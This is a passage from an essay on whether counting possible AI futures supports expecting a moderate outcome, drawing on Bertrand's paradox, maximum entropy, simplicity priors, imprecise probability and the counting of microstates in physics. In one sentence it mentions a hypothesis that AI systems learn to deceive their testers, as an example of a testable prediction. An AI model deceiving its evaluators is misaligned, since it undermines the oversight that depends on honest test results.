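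The rule would also disqualify every published list of AI futures. "Extinction" splits into deliberate killing and death as a side effect, and each entry on the list of 73 futures splits into earlier and later versions. Only detailed futures could satisfy the rule, so the strongest form of the counting argument has to be about them. But even detailed futures differ in continuous quantities such as dates and temperatures, and any range of these can be split into shorter ranges. One can start with a finite number of small ranges and let them shrink, but someone still has to decide whether to make them equal in length, area or some other respect, which was the original problem in cases like van Fraassen's cube factory.

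### Symmetries of the problem

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem does have a unique answer, which can be worked out from what the problem leaves unspecified. The problem doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer should not depend on either. Suppose someone throws long straws from far away at a floor with a circle drawn on it. If the probability of a long chord is a definite number, it should stay the same when the circle is made larger or smaller, or moved slightly to the left.

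Of the three answers, only 1/2 meets this requirement. If all distances from the centre and all directions are equally probable, the straws that cross any smaller circle inside the first one are also spread evenly over their distances from its centre. The other two methods fail the test. If either is used to spread straws over the large circle, the fraction of long chords in a tiny circle well away from the middle is close to 1/2, not the 1/3 or 1/4 that the method gives for the large circle.

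Jaynes's method is called transformation groups, after the sets of changes, such as shifts and rotations, that should not affect the answer. It works very well when a problem has enough symmetry. The objection is that someone has to decide which changes should not matter. For the straws, experience of throwing things at floors supports the choice.

For AI, the obvious candidates lead away from moderation. Take the number of survivors out of today's 8 billion people. If ignorance should be unaffected by a change of scale, so that multiplying every number by ten makes no difference, the probability is spread evenly over the logarithm, and the range from 2 to 6 billion gets only about 4.8%, as it did in the previous section. That calculation treated survivors and deaths differently. A forecaster who wants to treat them alike can spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the odds, survivors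 divided by deaths. With at least one survivor and at least one death,

P(2 to 6 billion) = ln 9 / (2 × ln 8,000,000,000) ≈ 4.8%.

The moderate range gets the same small share as before, and the two extremes now split the rest equally. Someone else could argue that adding a million survivors should not change our ignorance, which leads to a flat distribution and a probability of 50%. Nothing in the question favours one of these symmetries over the others.

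### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also promoted a rule for cases in which something is known. Entropy in this setting measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is separate from the physical entropy of a gas. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The maximum entropy rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, H, among those that fit what we know, so that we assume nothing more. If we know only that there are n alternatives, each gets a probability of 1/n.

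On a continuous scale, the shape of the answer depends on the facts that go in. At the maximum, the logarithm of the density has to be a constant plus multiples of whatever quantities the facts fix. If the only facts are a lowest and a highest possible value, there are no such quantities, so the density is constant and the distribution is flat. If the facts are a mean and a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, the density takes the form

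f(x) = C × exp(−ax − bx²).

On a line without ends, b must be positive, or the total probability would be infinite. The result is a bell curve with its peak at the mean. That peak comes from the mean and the variance, so it doesn't support expecting a moderate outcome, even though the rule that produced the curve was designed to assume as little as possible.

The table uses a scale of value from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), where "moderate" means between 25 and 75. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

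| What the forecaster puts in | Shape | P(moderate) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 0 and 100 | Flat | 50% |
| Limits, mean 50, standard deviation 15 | Peak in the middle | 90% |
| Limits, mean 50, standard deviation 40 | Peaks at both ends | 14% |
| Mean 50, standard deviation 28.9, no limits | Bell curve | 61% |

The distribution in the last row has the same mean and standard deviation as the flat distribution in the first row. Dropping the limits adds 11 percentage points to the moderate range, but it also puts 8% of the probability on values below the worst possible future or above the best.

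The second row looks like a confident moderate forecast, but much of the confidence comes from the assumed mean and standard deviation, not from the maximisation. By Chebyshev's inequality, any distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 has at least 64% of its probability between 25 and 75, so assuming those figures already makes extremes uncommon. Measurements can supply a standard deviation for adult heights, but there is no record of past transitions to advanced AI from which to calculate one.

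The maximum entropy rule also has the problem of scales. The entropy of a continuous distribution changes when the same quantity is expressed on a different scale, so the maximum can be a flat distribution over the number of survivors or a flat one over its logarithm, depending on the scale used. To get a single answer, the forecaster has to choose a reference measure first, and the rule doesn't provide one.

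### Starting with causes

Another approach is to use the structure of the world to choose the correct description of the possibilities. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes assigning equal probabilities at the most explanatorily basic level. Causes are more basic in this sense than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than wholes.

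In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag and switches a lamp on if it is red, or off if it is blue or green. The draw came first and determined the state of the lamp, so each colour gets a probability of 1/3, and the lamp has a 1/3 chance of being on, rather than the 1/2 that would follow from treating "on" and "off" as equally likely. In another example, a 100-mile journey took between one and two hours. Spreading probability evenly over the duration gives a 1/2 chance that it took less than an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over the speed, from 50 to 100 miles per hour, gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the speed caused the duration.

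The third example is close to a counting argument about the future. In it, scientists have created an artificial brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. The chance that the brain is in pain is 100,000 in 4 million, or 2.5%, rather than the 1/3 we would get by treating the three labels as equally likely, because the brain's physical state determines how it feels. If futures were like brain states, counting detailed futures would be better than counting labels, and a moderate outcome would be probable if a large majority of those futures were moderate.

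Huemer's main aim was to justify learning from experience. Suppose a process can produce A or B each time, and nothing else is known about it. Giving every sequence of As and Bs the same probability makes learning impossible, because after any number of As the next result is still 50/50. Huemer instead assumes that a fixed chance of producing A explains the sequence, and he spreads probability evenly over the possible values of that chance. After i As in a row, the probability of another A is then (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is 99% after 98 As.

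Applying Huemer's rule to the survivor count replaces separate coin tosses with one shared chance of survival, which might be anything from 0 to 1. Every number of survivors then becomes equally probable. In a world of three people, the probability of extinction is 1/4 rather than 1/8. In a world of 8 billion, the probability that between 2 and 6 billion people survive falls from almost 100% to 50%. If a shared chance does explain who survives, the rule removes most of the support that a naive count of the possible lists of who lives and who dies seemed to give to moderate outcomes.

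That proviso makes the rule hard to apply because, as Huemer acknowledges, people often don't know what the most basic level is. The natural advice is to use the deepest level one knows about and revise later, so a chemist who spreads probability over arrangements of atoms has to start again on learning that atoms have parts. Even the defence of learning depends on a disputed view in metaphysics. If chances and laws of nature are only summaries of what happens, as some followers of David Hume believe, then particular events are more basic than chances, and the rule again gives equal weight to the sequences.

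For AI, the rule is a reason not to spread probability over outcomes at all, since "moderate" and "extinction" describe results. The more basic variables might be how hard it is to control advanced AI, how fast progress goes, or how much governments cooperate. But to calculate the probability of a moderate outcome from these, a forecaster has to know which combinations of causes lead to which outcomes. Much of the appeal of counting was that it seemed not to require this knowledge.

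### Favouring simple hypotheses

Schwarz uses an example of 1,000 ravens to show that another natural way of assigning equal weights also blocks learning. The first 100 ravens have turned out to be black. If every way of colouring the other 900 black or white is equally probable, the chance that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰, however suggestive the first 100 were. Generalising from experience requires giving more weight to "all ravens are black" than to a random-looking pattern of black and white, and a plausible reason for doing so is that it is simpler.

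The most exact version of this idea measures a hypothesis by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates what the hypothesis predicts. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's weight, so a program of length K gives a weight proportional to 2^(−K). The program lengths set the weights, so nobody has to divide the possibilities into equal parts. Hypotheses with a simple pattern can become the most probable as evidence arrives.

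But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language the shortest description of a catastrophic future takes 10 bits, while a moderate one and a utopian one take 13 each. The weights are then 8 to 1 to 1, and the moderate future gets 10%. In a language with a short word for the moderate future, that future might take 10 bits and the others 13, which would give it 80%. Real descriptions would be far longer, but only the differences in length matter. Such reversals are limited, because a translator of fixed length allows a program written in one language to run in another. Enough evidence of the right kind will therefore overcome the difference.

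*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on LessWrong, discusses whether that evidence exists for AI. It describes two perfect reasoners who use different languages. One language is built around the difficulty of aligning AI, as in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and makes catastrophic futures short to describe. The other is built around Nick Bostrom's comparison of AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and makes safe futures short to describe. If both groups of hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far equally well, the evidence gives neither reasoner a reason to change the probabilities that came with their language. Moderate hypotheses don't avoid this problem, since a large enough advantage for one side in one of the languages shifts them toward that side too.

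A commenter objected that aliens who see a Moon-sized object heading for their planet can predict extinction even if nothing has ever hit them before, because they know physics, and that people likewise know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics. The post's author replied that the aliens agree about gravity, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. That difference is real, but the argument still requires both sides to make the same predictions about everything short of the catastrophe. A theory that AI systems learn to deceive their testers should predict different test results today than a theory that they don't. To the extent that the predictions differ, evidence can narrow the disagreement, but the evidence would then justify the forecast, rather than the simplicity rule.

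### Averaging over every choice

If no single way of spreading probability stands out, perhaps it is fair to average over all of them. In 2014, Diederik Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi proposed this for Bertrand's problem. They first fixed the physical object, such as a stick, and treated the way someone throws it as the remaining unknown. Each way of throwing corresponds to a probability distribution over where the stick lands.

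Their construction divides the range of landing positions into equal cells. With two cells, there are three distributions to consider: all the probability on the left cell, all of it on the right, or an even spread over both. The average of the three gives each cell 1/2. With n cells there are 2ⁿ − 1 such distributions, and the average again gives every cell the same probability, because each distribution that favours one cell is matched by another that equally favours a different cell. For the stick, this gives 1/2.

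The philosopher Nicholas Shackel criticises the proposal in a chapter of his 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. As Sassoli de Bianchi sets out the objections, one is that averaging over distributions requires a second distribution to weight them. There are infinitely many possible second distributions, none is *the* uniform one, and they give different results. The paradox therefore recurs in the choice of the second distribution, and appealing to a third starts an endless regress. Shackel also objects that the landing positions are only one way of naming the chords, and that other names lead to other averages.

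Sassoli de Bianchi replies that nobody has to choose among the second-level weights, as long as cutting the range into cells of equal length and rearranging the cells leaves the weights unchanged. Every set of weights that meets this condition has the same average distribution, which is flat. If two equal cells had different average probabilities, exchanging them would change the average, which the condition rules out.

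This answers the regress, but the proof relies on cells of equal length, and Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that averaging cannot justify that choice. No distribution stays the same under every way of stretching parts of the range and compressing others. For example, a flat distribution from 0 to 2 gives the lower half a probability of 1/2 and the lowest quarter 1/4. Squeezing the lower half into the lowest quarter raises that quarter's probability to 1/2. The notion of size has to come from the physical object. For a stick thrown on a plane, a good candidate is the only measure on straight lines that stays the same when the plane is shifted or turned, which leads to Jaynes's answer of 1/2.

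Shackel also raised the simpler option of averaging the three classical answers, which gives (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36. Sassoli de Bianchi regards this as the answer to a different question, in which someone first picks at random between a stick, two pebbles and one pebble. The AI equivalent is to average over lists. The list of 73 futures gave "somewhat normal" futures 31.5%, 12.5% or 8.3%, depending on where the equal weights went, and these figures average about 17%. But that average depends on there being only three ways to assign the weights, and a fourth would change it.

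A fuller average does not help the counting argument either. If there are N detailed futures and the second-level weights treat them all alike, the average gives each future a probability of 1/N and a moderate outcome M/N, as in step 4. The averaging adds nothing because the choice to treat detailed futures alike was made at the start, and nothing comparable to the plane and the stick supports that choice.

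### White's defence of indifference

The philosopher Roger White has argued that critics blame the wrong thing. His principle is weaker than the one that causes most of the problems. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* (Gallow, 2022) contrasts the two. The stronger principle holds that, without evidence, all the possibilities someone recognises are on a par. The weaker one, which Gallow attributes to Keynes and White, gives equal probability only to claims that the evidence supports symmetrically, and does not specify which claims those are.

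The survival lists illustrate White's argument. Suppose the evidence is symmetrical between extinction and survival, and also between extinction and *partial* survival, in which a large part of humanity dies. Then it should be symmetrical between partial survival and survival. But survival includes both partial and near-complete survival, so the evidence must favour survival over partial survival unless near-complete survival is ruled out. This contradiction arises before any probabilities are assigned, so it doesn't depend on the principle that possibilities with symmetrical evidence are equally probable. At least one of the judgements of symmetry must therefore be false.

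Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's defence fails. One can resist it by denying that the third judgement follows from the first two. Evidence can fail to favour either of two claims without being evenly balanced between them, just as a novel may be neither better nor worse than a symphony, nor exactly as good. We can test for this by adding a small piece of evidence. If the evidence about extinction and survival were exactly balanced, one more expert signing an open letter should tip it. But many people who can't say which is more probable would still be unable to say after the extra signature.

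Either way, White's argument does little to support the counting argument. If he is right, the principle is true but applies only where the possibilities really are symmetrical, so someone has to show that detailed AI futures are symmetrical with one another. Not knowing of a reason to favour one future isn't enough, because the person who gave extinction and survival 1/2 each didn't know of a reason to favour either.

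### Refusing to give one number

Some philosophers conclude that evidence this poor does not call for a single probability. The usual model of imprecise probability represents a person's opinion as a set of distributions, and one outcome counts as more probable than another only if every distribution in the set agrees. If the set contains the three weightings of the 73 futures, the probability of a "somewhat normal" future ranges from about 8% to about 32%, and that of extinction from about 15% to about 38%. The first weighting makes a "somewhat normal" future more probable than extinction, and the other two make extinction more probable. On this model, then, neither outcome is more probable, and they are not equally probable either.

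One objection is that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as the single number they replace. Norton's objection is more basic. He argues that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance because they have to add up. The probabilities in each distribution in a set still have to add up, so he thinks the set only imitates complete ignorance. He would rather accept that some questions are beyond the limits of probability.

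The best-known reply is that people can't avoid having probabilities, because their choices reveal them. The most someone would pay for a ticket that pays $100 if the future turns out "somewhat normal" shows how probable they think that is. A person with imprecise probabilities might buy the ticket below $8, sell it above $32 and do neither in between, but people can't always decline to bet. Someone deciding how much to save for a retirement 30 years away is betting on what the world will be like, even if they save nothing.

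Adlam (2024) notes in *Against Self-Location* that acting as if one had a probability is different from being required to have it, but sets the difference aside in that paper. A forced choice can come from caution, habit or a mental coin toss, and the same person might choose differently tomorrow with no new information. But suppose the reply works, and everyone who saves for retirement has a precise probability for a moderate AI future. A saver who would pay $60 for the ticket then has a probability of 60%, but the price would be the same whether that confidence came from a count of futures, from reading about AI or from an optimistic temperament.

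## How physics justifies counting microstates

Physicists also forecast by counting possibilities, and their forecasts come true. For example, they predict that the air in a room won't collect in one half of it, and nobody has seen it do so. A count of AI futures could have some of the same credibility if the conditions that make the physical count reliable also hold for AI.

### Arrangements of a gas

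A microstate is the exact state of every particle in a system. A macrostate is a large-scale condition, such as a certain pressure and temperature, that many microstates share. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected the two through entropy. If W microstates share a macrostate, its entropy is

S = k ln W,

where k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone in Vienna, although Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, point out that he never wrote it in quite that form. Because of the logarithm, the entropies of two separate boxes add up, while their numbers of microstates multiply.

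If a box holds 100 particles and we track only which half each one is in, there are 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of particles in the left half defines the macrostate.

| Particles in the left half | Microstates (W) | Entropy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 8 in 10³¹ |
| 75 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 53.8k | 2 in 10 million |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 64.8k | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 66.8k | 8.0% |

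The last column gives every microstate the same weight, so the chance that all the particles are on the left is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An exact even split is the most probable macrostate but still has a chance of only 8%. A roughly even split, with 40 to 60 particles on the left, has a chance of 96%. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the share in the left half typically differs from one half by about 3 parts in a million million. (The calculation treats the particles as independent, which would be wrong for the atoms in a magnet.)

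Someone could instead give equal weight to each of the 101 macrostates in this example. The probability that all the particles are on the left would then be 1/101. AI futures present the same choice between weighting labels and weighting detailed possibilities, but anyone can check the answer for a gas.

### Volumes that motion preserves

A real gas has infinitely many possible arrangements, because its particles can be anywhere in the box and move at any speed. Physicists describe it with phase space, an abstract space in which a single point fixes the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every particle. Each particle needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, so the phase space of 100 particles has 600 dimensions. W becomes a volume in this space, and the assumption that equal volumes are equally probable needs a justification.

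Ignorance is a poor explanation, for the reason the factory's iron cubes illustrated. When people propose a uniform distribution because they know nothing, Baldovin and colleagues ask "uniform with respect to which variables?"

A better explanation starts from how particles move. If every state in a region of phase space evolves by the laws of mechanics, the region may stretch in some directions and shrink in others, but its volume stays the same. This is Liouville's theorem. In the simplest case, a particle of mass m moves freely along a line with constant momentum p, so it travels a distance pt/m in time t. If we plot position against momentum, a rectangle of starting states becomes a parallelogram, because faster particles travel further. The parallelogram has the same area as the rectangle because its base and height are the same.

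Liouville's theorem implies that if equal volumes of phase space are equally probable at noon, they are still equally probable at one o'clock, so nobody has to justify applying equal weights at a particular moment.

This test excludes some measures but doesn't single one out, because many pass it. For example, the motion also preserves any probability density that depends only on the energy. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, gives the extreme case of a system in which nothing ever moves, so every measure is preserved.

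Werndl also describes two simple rules for moving a number x between 0 and 1. The tent map doubles x if it is below 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with 2(1 − x). The logistic map replaces x with 4x(1 − x). A flat distribution stays flat under the tent map. Under the logistic map it does not, since after one step half the probability is in the top quarter of the range. The standard measure for the logistic map, which that map does preserve, has the density

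f(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x))),

which is highest near 0 and 1. The middle half of the range, from 0.25 to 0.75, has a size of 1/2 by the tent map's measure and 1/3 by the logistic map's. Both maps have the same possible states and differ only in how those states change, so even a perfect list of possible states can't show how large its middle is.

Werndl uses the logistic map to argue against the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, who had tried to derive the right measure from counting alone. Pitowsky counted finite strings of zeros and ones, extended the count to infinite strings, and read each string as a binary number between 0 and 1. This produces the flat measure. Werndl shows that another one-to-one way of turning strings into numbers produces the logistic map's measure instead.

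### Systems that explore their possibilities

Ergodicity narrows the choice further. A system is ergodic if its phase space cannot be divided into regions of non-negligible volume with no motion between them. George Birkhoff proved that, from almost every starting point, the share of time an ergodic system spends in a region equals that region's share of the volume. Someone who looks at the system at a random moment will therefore find it in a given macrostate with a probability proportional to that macrostate's volume. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, base the physicists' measure on this kind of behaviour and reject the idea that the measure expresses a lack of information, because "nothing can be derived from ignorance".

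Werndl proves, under some further assumptions, that an ergodic system has only one suitable measure. Mathematicians have shown that hard spheres bouncing off one another are ergodic, but the evidence for more realistic systems comes largely from computer simulations. Another problem is that a gas would need far longer than any human timescale to explore all its microstates. Schiffrin and Wald reply that the gas loses memory of its starting state much sooner, once its particles have had time to collide and cross the box.

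Some systems continue to depend on their starting state. In work completed in 1955, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated chains of up to 64 particles joined by slightly irregular springs. They put all the energy into one pattern of vibration and expected it to spread evenly over the others, as equal weights on microstates predict. Instead, as Baldovin and colleagues recount, almost all of it eventually returned to the first pattern. The forecast was wrong even though the microstates were counted correctly, because the chain's motion did not take it through them.

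### Nearly all microstates

Another defence of counting makes weaker assumptions about the measure. A property is typical if it holds for nearly all microstates under a stated measure. The measure only has to distinguish very large sets from very small ones, so people might disagree about its details and still agree about what is typical. Hubert (2020) holds in *Reviving Frequentism* that typicality is the same under every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to ordinary phase-space volume, meaning that it assigns zero size to any set with zero volume.

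Werndl connects typicality to how people prepare experiments. Nobody can prepare a gas so precisely that shifting a region of phase space slightly would greatly change the chance that the gas starts in it. For any extended region, at least one method of preparation could produce a state inside it. From these two assumptions and the requirement that motion preserves the measure, Werndl proves that the standard measure is suitable and that every other suitable measure assigns size zero to the same sets.

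But the gathering of a gas in one half of its box does not have a size of zero. Its volume is tiny, and a smooth measure can still put 99% of its weight there, in the form of a tall, narrow hill over that region. Such measures have practical uses. Anyone who compresses a gas with a piston and then pulls the piston out has prepared a gas that a measure of this kind describes. Smooth measures therefore agree about what is typical only if none of them puts great weight on tiny sets. One way to guarantee this is to limit how far they can differ. If the density of a rival measure ν is never more than c times that of the standard measure μ, then for every set A,

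ν(A) ≤ c × μ(A).

Even if c is one million, the chance of finding all 100 particles on the left is at most 8 in 10²⁵. Werndl's second version of the argument includes a similar limit, and Werndl concedes that the assumptions about preparation are open to dispute.

The word "most" might still conceal an assumption that all microstates are equally probable. Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026) consider this objection in *Grand-Canonical Typicality*. They study a small region that exchanges energy and particles with the large quantum system around it, and show that for most states of the whole system, the region's behaviour closely matches the grand-canonical distribution, the textbook formula for such exchanges. They say that the equal weights behind "most" have "nothing to do with anybody's knowledge". They define a system as being in thermal equilibrium when it behaves like the overwhelming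 majority of microstates with the same energy. They add that if the probabilities were only degrees of belief, physics could not explain how stars formed before there was anyone to have beliefs.

This defence works well for a gas in equilibrium. It doesn't show which systems are in equilibrium, and living things, for example, are not.

Counting microstates also fails for the past. Most microstates that fit a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to a fully melted cube an hour later, which is correct. But the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so most of those microstates also imply that the cube was more melted an hour ago, when someone had actually just taken it out of the freezer. Schiffrin and Wald note that wherever entropy increases, a system's actual history is extremely rare among the histories that fit its present large-scale state. We need to know how the system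 started to infer its past correctly.

### Experiments that changed the count

Even the number of microstates is partly an experimental result. Suppose two particles of the same kind can each be in a left or a right cell, and each cell is a single quantum state. Classical physics distinguishes the particles, so there are four arrangements, two of which have one particle in each cell. For bosons, such as the photons that make up light, swapping the two particles does not produce a new arrangement, so there are only three. Fermions, such as electrons, cannot share a state, so two identical fermions with the same spin have only one arrangement.

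| Type of particle | Both left | One in each | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bosons | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Identical fermions, same spin state | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row gives equal weights to its own arrangements, so we can't use the principle of indifference to choose between the rows, but we can use measurements. If we count photons as independent classical particles, we get a formula for the glow of hot objects that works at high frequencies but fails at low ones. In 1924 the physicist Satyendra Nath Bose derived the correct formula by counting photons as indistinguishable. For metals, the classical count predicts that free electrons absorb roughly a hundred times more heat at room temperature than they do, and the fermion count removes the discrepancy.

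The boson row weights the macrostates equally, which is the rule that failed for air. If 100 bosons had only two equally accessible states available, the probability of finding them all in the left one would be 1/101. Air behaves differently because its molecules have far more states available than there are molecules, so two molecules rarely occupy the same state.

A related problem, the Gibbs paradox, appeared before quantum mechanics. A partition divides a box that holds 50 particles of the same gas on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each particle can move through twice the volume. If the particles have separate identities, W grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ and the entropy rises by 69k. The rise would be real if the two sides held different gases, but here nothing measurable has changed, and putting the partition back restores the original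 condition. Dividing each count by the number of ways to relabel the particles that can trade places solves the problem. That number is 50! × 50! before the removal and 100! after it, so W grows by a factor of only about 12.6 and the entropy rises by 2.5k, which is negligible per particle in a gas of ordinary size. Baldovin and colleagues consider this the right way to count unlabelled particles in classical physics too. The correction leaves the probabilities for the 100-particle box unchanged, because it divides every count there by the same number.

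### Equal odds on a roulette wheel

Some physical systems produce equal odds even if nobody assumes that their starting states are equally probable. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the example of a roulette wheel with narrow sectors that alternate between red and black. Suppose there are 36 equal sectors, a typical spin lasts 20 turns, and friction slows the wheel at a constant rate. The number of turns grows with the square of the starting speed, so a 0.07% increase in speed moves the result from a red sector to the next black one. A 10% range of speeds covers about 150 sectors.

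No croupier controls the speed that finely. The probability of red is close to 1/2 for one who usually spins fast and also for one who usually spins slowly, because any smooth spread of speeds covers many narrow bands of both colours. If w is the width of a sector in turns, the croupier's distribution over the number of turns has a single peak, and g is its height in probability per turn, then

|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ w × g.

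For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn, g is about 0.4, so the probability of red is within 1.1 percentage points of 1/2. If the croupier can repeat a spin to within a hundredth of a turn, g is very large and the limit is useless. The probability of red depends on how much of the wheel is red, not on the number of colours. If each red sector were twice as wide as each black one, the probability would be close to 2/3.

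This result holds because the same proportion of starting speeds leads to red in every small range, a property the philosopher Michael Strevens calls microconstancy. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold applies the argument to people's opinions about the speed. Two observers may disagree about how fast the croupier tends to spin the wheel, but if both opinions are reasonably smooth, the wheel's dynamics lead them to nearly the same probability for red.

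Hubert traces this approach back to the physiologist Johannes von Kries, who in 1886 defined the probability of an event by the range of starting conditions that produce it. If C is that range, C* the range that does not produce the event, and m a measure, the probability is

p = m(C) / (m(C) + m(C*)).

Von Kries set three conditions for such a ratio to be meaningful. The ranges must be comparable, meaning there is a non-arbitrary way to say that one is twice the size of another. They must be indifferent, meaning nothing known favours part of one over an equal part of another. They must also be original, meaning that tracing them back to earlier causes would not change their ratio. Few everyday uncertainties meet all three, and von Kries accepted that most have no numerical probability. As Hubert notes, von Kries still needed a form of the principle of indifference to treat equal parts as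 equally probable, and his measure could depend on what the person building the model knew. Hubert's own theory avoids both problems by always using the phase space of physics.

### Universes without an agreed count

Cosmologists have tried to extend the counting of microstates to whole universes. Many think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion, and some have asked how probable that was. In a simple model, two numbers describe a universe at a given rate of expansion: its size and the strength of the field that drives inflation. General relativity provides a measure for sets of such universes that stays the same as they evolve, much like the volume in Liouville's theorem. But size has no upper limit, so the measure of all universes is infinite, as is the measure of those that inflate, and the share that inflate is therefore undefined.

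Schiffrin and Wald compare this to asking what share of the positive whole numbers are even. In the usual order, the answer is 1/2. If the order is 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the answer is 1/3. Both lists contain the same numbers.

The natural remedy for universes is to ignore those above some size, find the share that inflate, and then keep raising the limit. The result depends on when the limit applies. Schiffrin and Wald calculate the probability that a universe stretched in every direction by a factor of at least 10²⁶. Using the same measure, they get 0.99996 if the limit applies early in the universe's history and about 10⁻⁸⁰ if it applies at the end of inflation. Inflation makes a universe enormous, so a late limit removes nearly all the universes that inflated.

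Two teams published conflicting results of this kind, one by considering universes entering inflation and the other by considering universes leaving it. Curiel (2015), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, finds that each had plausible physical reasons for its method. Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) puts the lower of the two published figures at 1 in 10⁸⁵ and describes as far from finished the search for a measure that respects all the symmetries of general relativity. *Non-minimally coupled loop quantum inflation with inverse-volume corrections* (2026) notes that the natural measure still gives an infinite total, because it includes infinitely many almost flat universes.

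Even a finite total volume would not be enough to justify counting the universe's microstates. Schiffrin and Wald list three circumstances in which the usual justification for treating equal volumes of phase space as equally likely fails: the system cannot explore all its states, it has not had time to lose the influence of its initial state, or the rules that govern it change as fast as it settles down. The universe as a whole meets all three. The remaining option is to suppose that its initial conditions were picked at random, as if by a blindfolded creator throwing darts at phase space. Schiffrin and Wald call this "an unsupported hypothesis", and Curiel thinks it does not even qualify as a hypothesis.

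Cosmologists often use "measure problem" to mean a related difficulty that Schiffrin and Wald set aside. If inflation goes on forever somewhere, it produces infinitely many regions containing observers, and predictions about what observers see depend on how we weight those regions. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says this problem "has not been fully solved" but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. People who disagree about the measure can therefore sometimes still make the same forecast.

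### Four tests for a count of AI futures

A count deserves the trust people place in the physics of gases if its states are specified independently of the question, its measure is tied to the dynamics, its results hold under another reasonable measure, and people can repeatedly check the count against data.

Physicists described particles by position and momentum long before anyone used those variables to ask about the left half of a box, and they use the same microstates to study pressure and heat. The published lists of AI futures fail this first test because their writers sorted the possibilities by the outcomes that interested them. Futures described by the state of every particle on Earth could pass it. But almost every arrangement of Earth's atoms with the same total energy contains no living things or computers, so weighting those arrangements equally would make extinction practically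 certain, with or without AI.

That would be an absurd forecast, because the world starts from its present condition and changes through particular processes. A sensible physical version of the counting argument therefore has to start from the microstates that fit the world as it is today:

P(moderate) = μ(present microstates that lead to a moderate outcome) / μ(all present microstates).

Here μ could be the ordinary volume in phase space, which is tied to the dynamics, so this version passes the second test in principle. But working out the ratio requires knowing how companies, governments and AI systems will behave, and that knowledge would make counting unnecessary.

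All three circumstances that Schiffrin and Wald describe apply to a measure placed directly on social outcomes. History does not pass through every possible future, the next few decades depend heavily on where they start, and new AI systems and laws keep changing the rules. Extinction adds another problem because it is permanent. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, indefinitely. After about 700 years, the probability of extinction reaches one half, and the only distribution that this process preserves assigns extinction a probability of 1. If we required a preserved measure, as physicists do for a gas, moderate outcomes would therefore get a probability of zero.

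The result of the third test depends heavily on the size of the majority. Spread-out arrangements of a gas outnumber the others by so much that the prediction would still hold under a millionfold bias in the measure. If moderate AI futures outnumber extreme ones by ten to one, a measure that gives each extreme future ten times the weight makes the odds even. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale cut the probability of a moderate number of survivors about tenfold.

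The choice of measure would hardly matter if AI futures resembled a roulette wheel, with different outcomes alternating in narrow bands. Let x be the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, from 0 to 1. Suppose the easiest third of the range leads to a near-best outcome, the middle third to a moderate one and the hardest third to catastrophe. Someone who spreads probability evenly over x gives each outcome 1/3, while a pessimist with the density 3x² gives them 4%, 26% and 70%. If the outcomes instead alternated in 300 narrow bands, the pessimist would also put each within half a percentage point of 1/3. Small accidents may well decide some features of the future in this way, such as which company leads in a given year. But if the difficulty of control matters as people on both sides of the debate suppose, neighbouring values of x should usually lead to similar outcomes. The bands would then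 be broad, and the choice of measure would matter.

For the fourth test, physicists have measured many gases, and casinos can record every spin of a wheel. Baldovin and colleagues quote the physicist Shang-keng Ma on someone who knows nothing about the city of Hsinchu and concludes that it must rain there six months of the year, because it either rains or doesn't. Ma advises getting the past records from the weather office. No such records exist for the arrival of advanced AI, which will happen only once, and if it ends in extinction, nobody will be alive to check the forecasts. Someone could test the method on a smaller scale by taking old lists of scenarios for nuclear power or the internet, weighting the scenarios equally, and checking how often the moderate ones came true. A good result would support moderate forecasts for AI to the extent that AI resembles those technologies, regardless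 of how many moderate futures anyone can list.

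## When many separate factors produce a middling result

A defender of moderation can count combinations of factors instead of scenarios. How well the future goes presumably depends on many separate factors, such as whether people can control advanced AI, whether new medicines reach the poor, whether elections still remove governments, and whether the major powers avoid war. An extremely good or extremely bad future requires nearly all of these to go well or nearly all to go badly. Most combinations are mixed, so someone counting this way would expect a mixed future.

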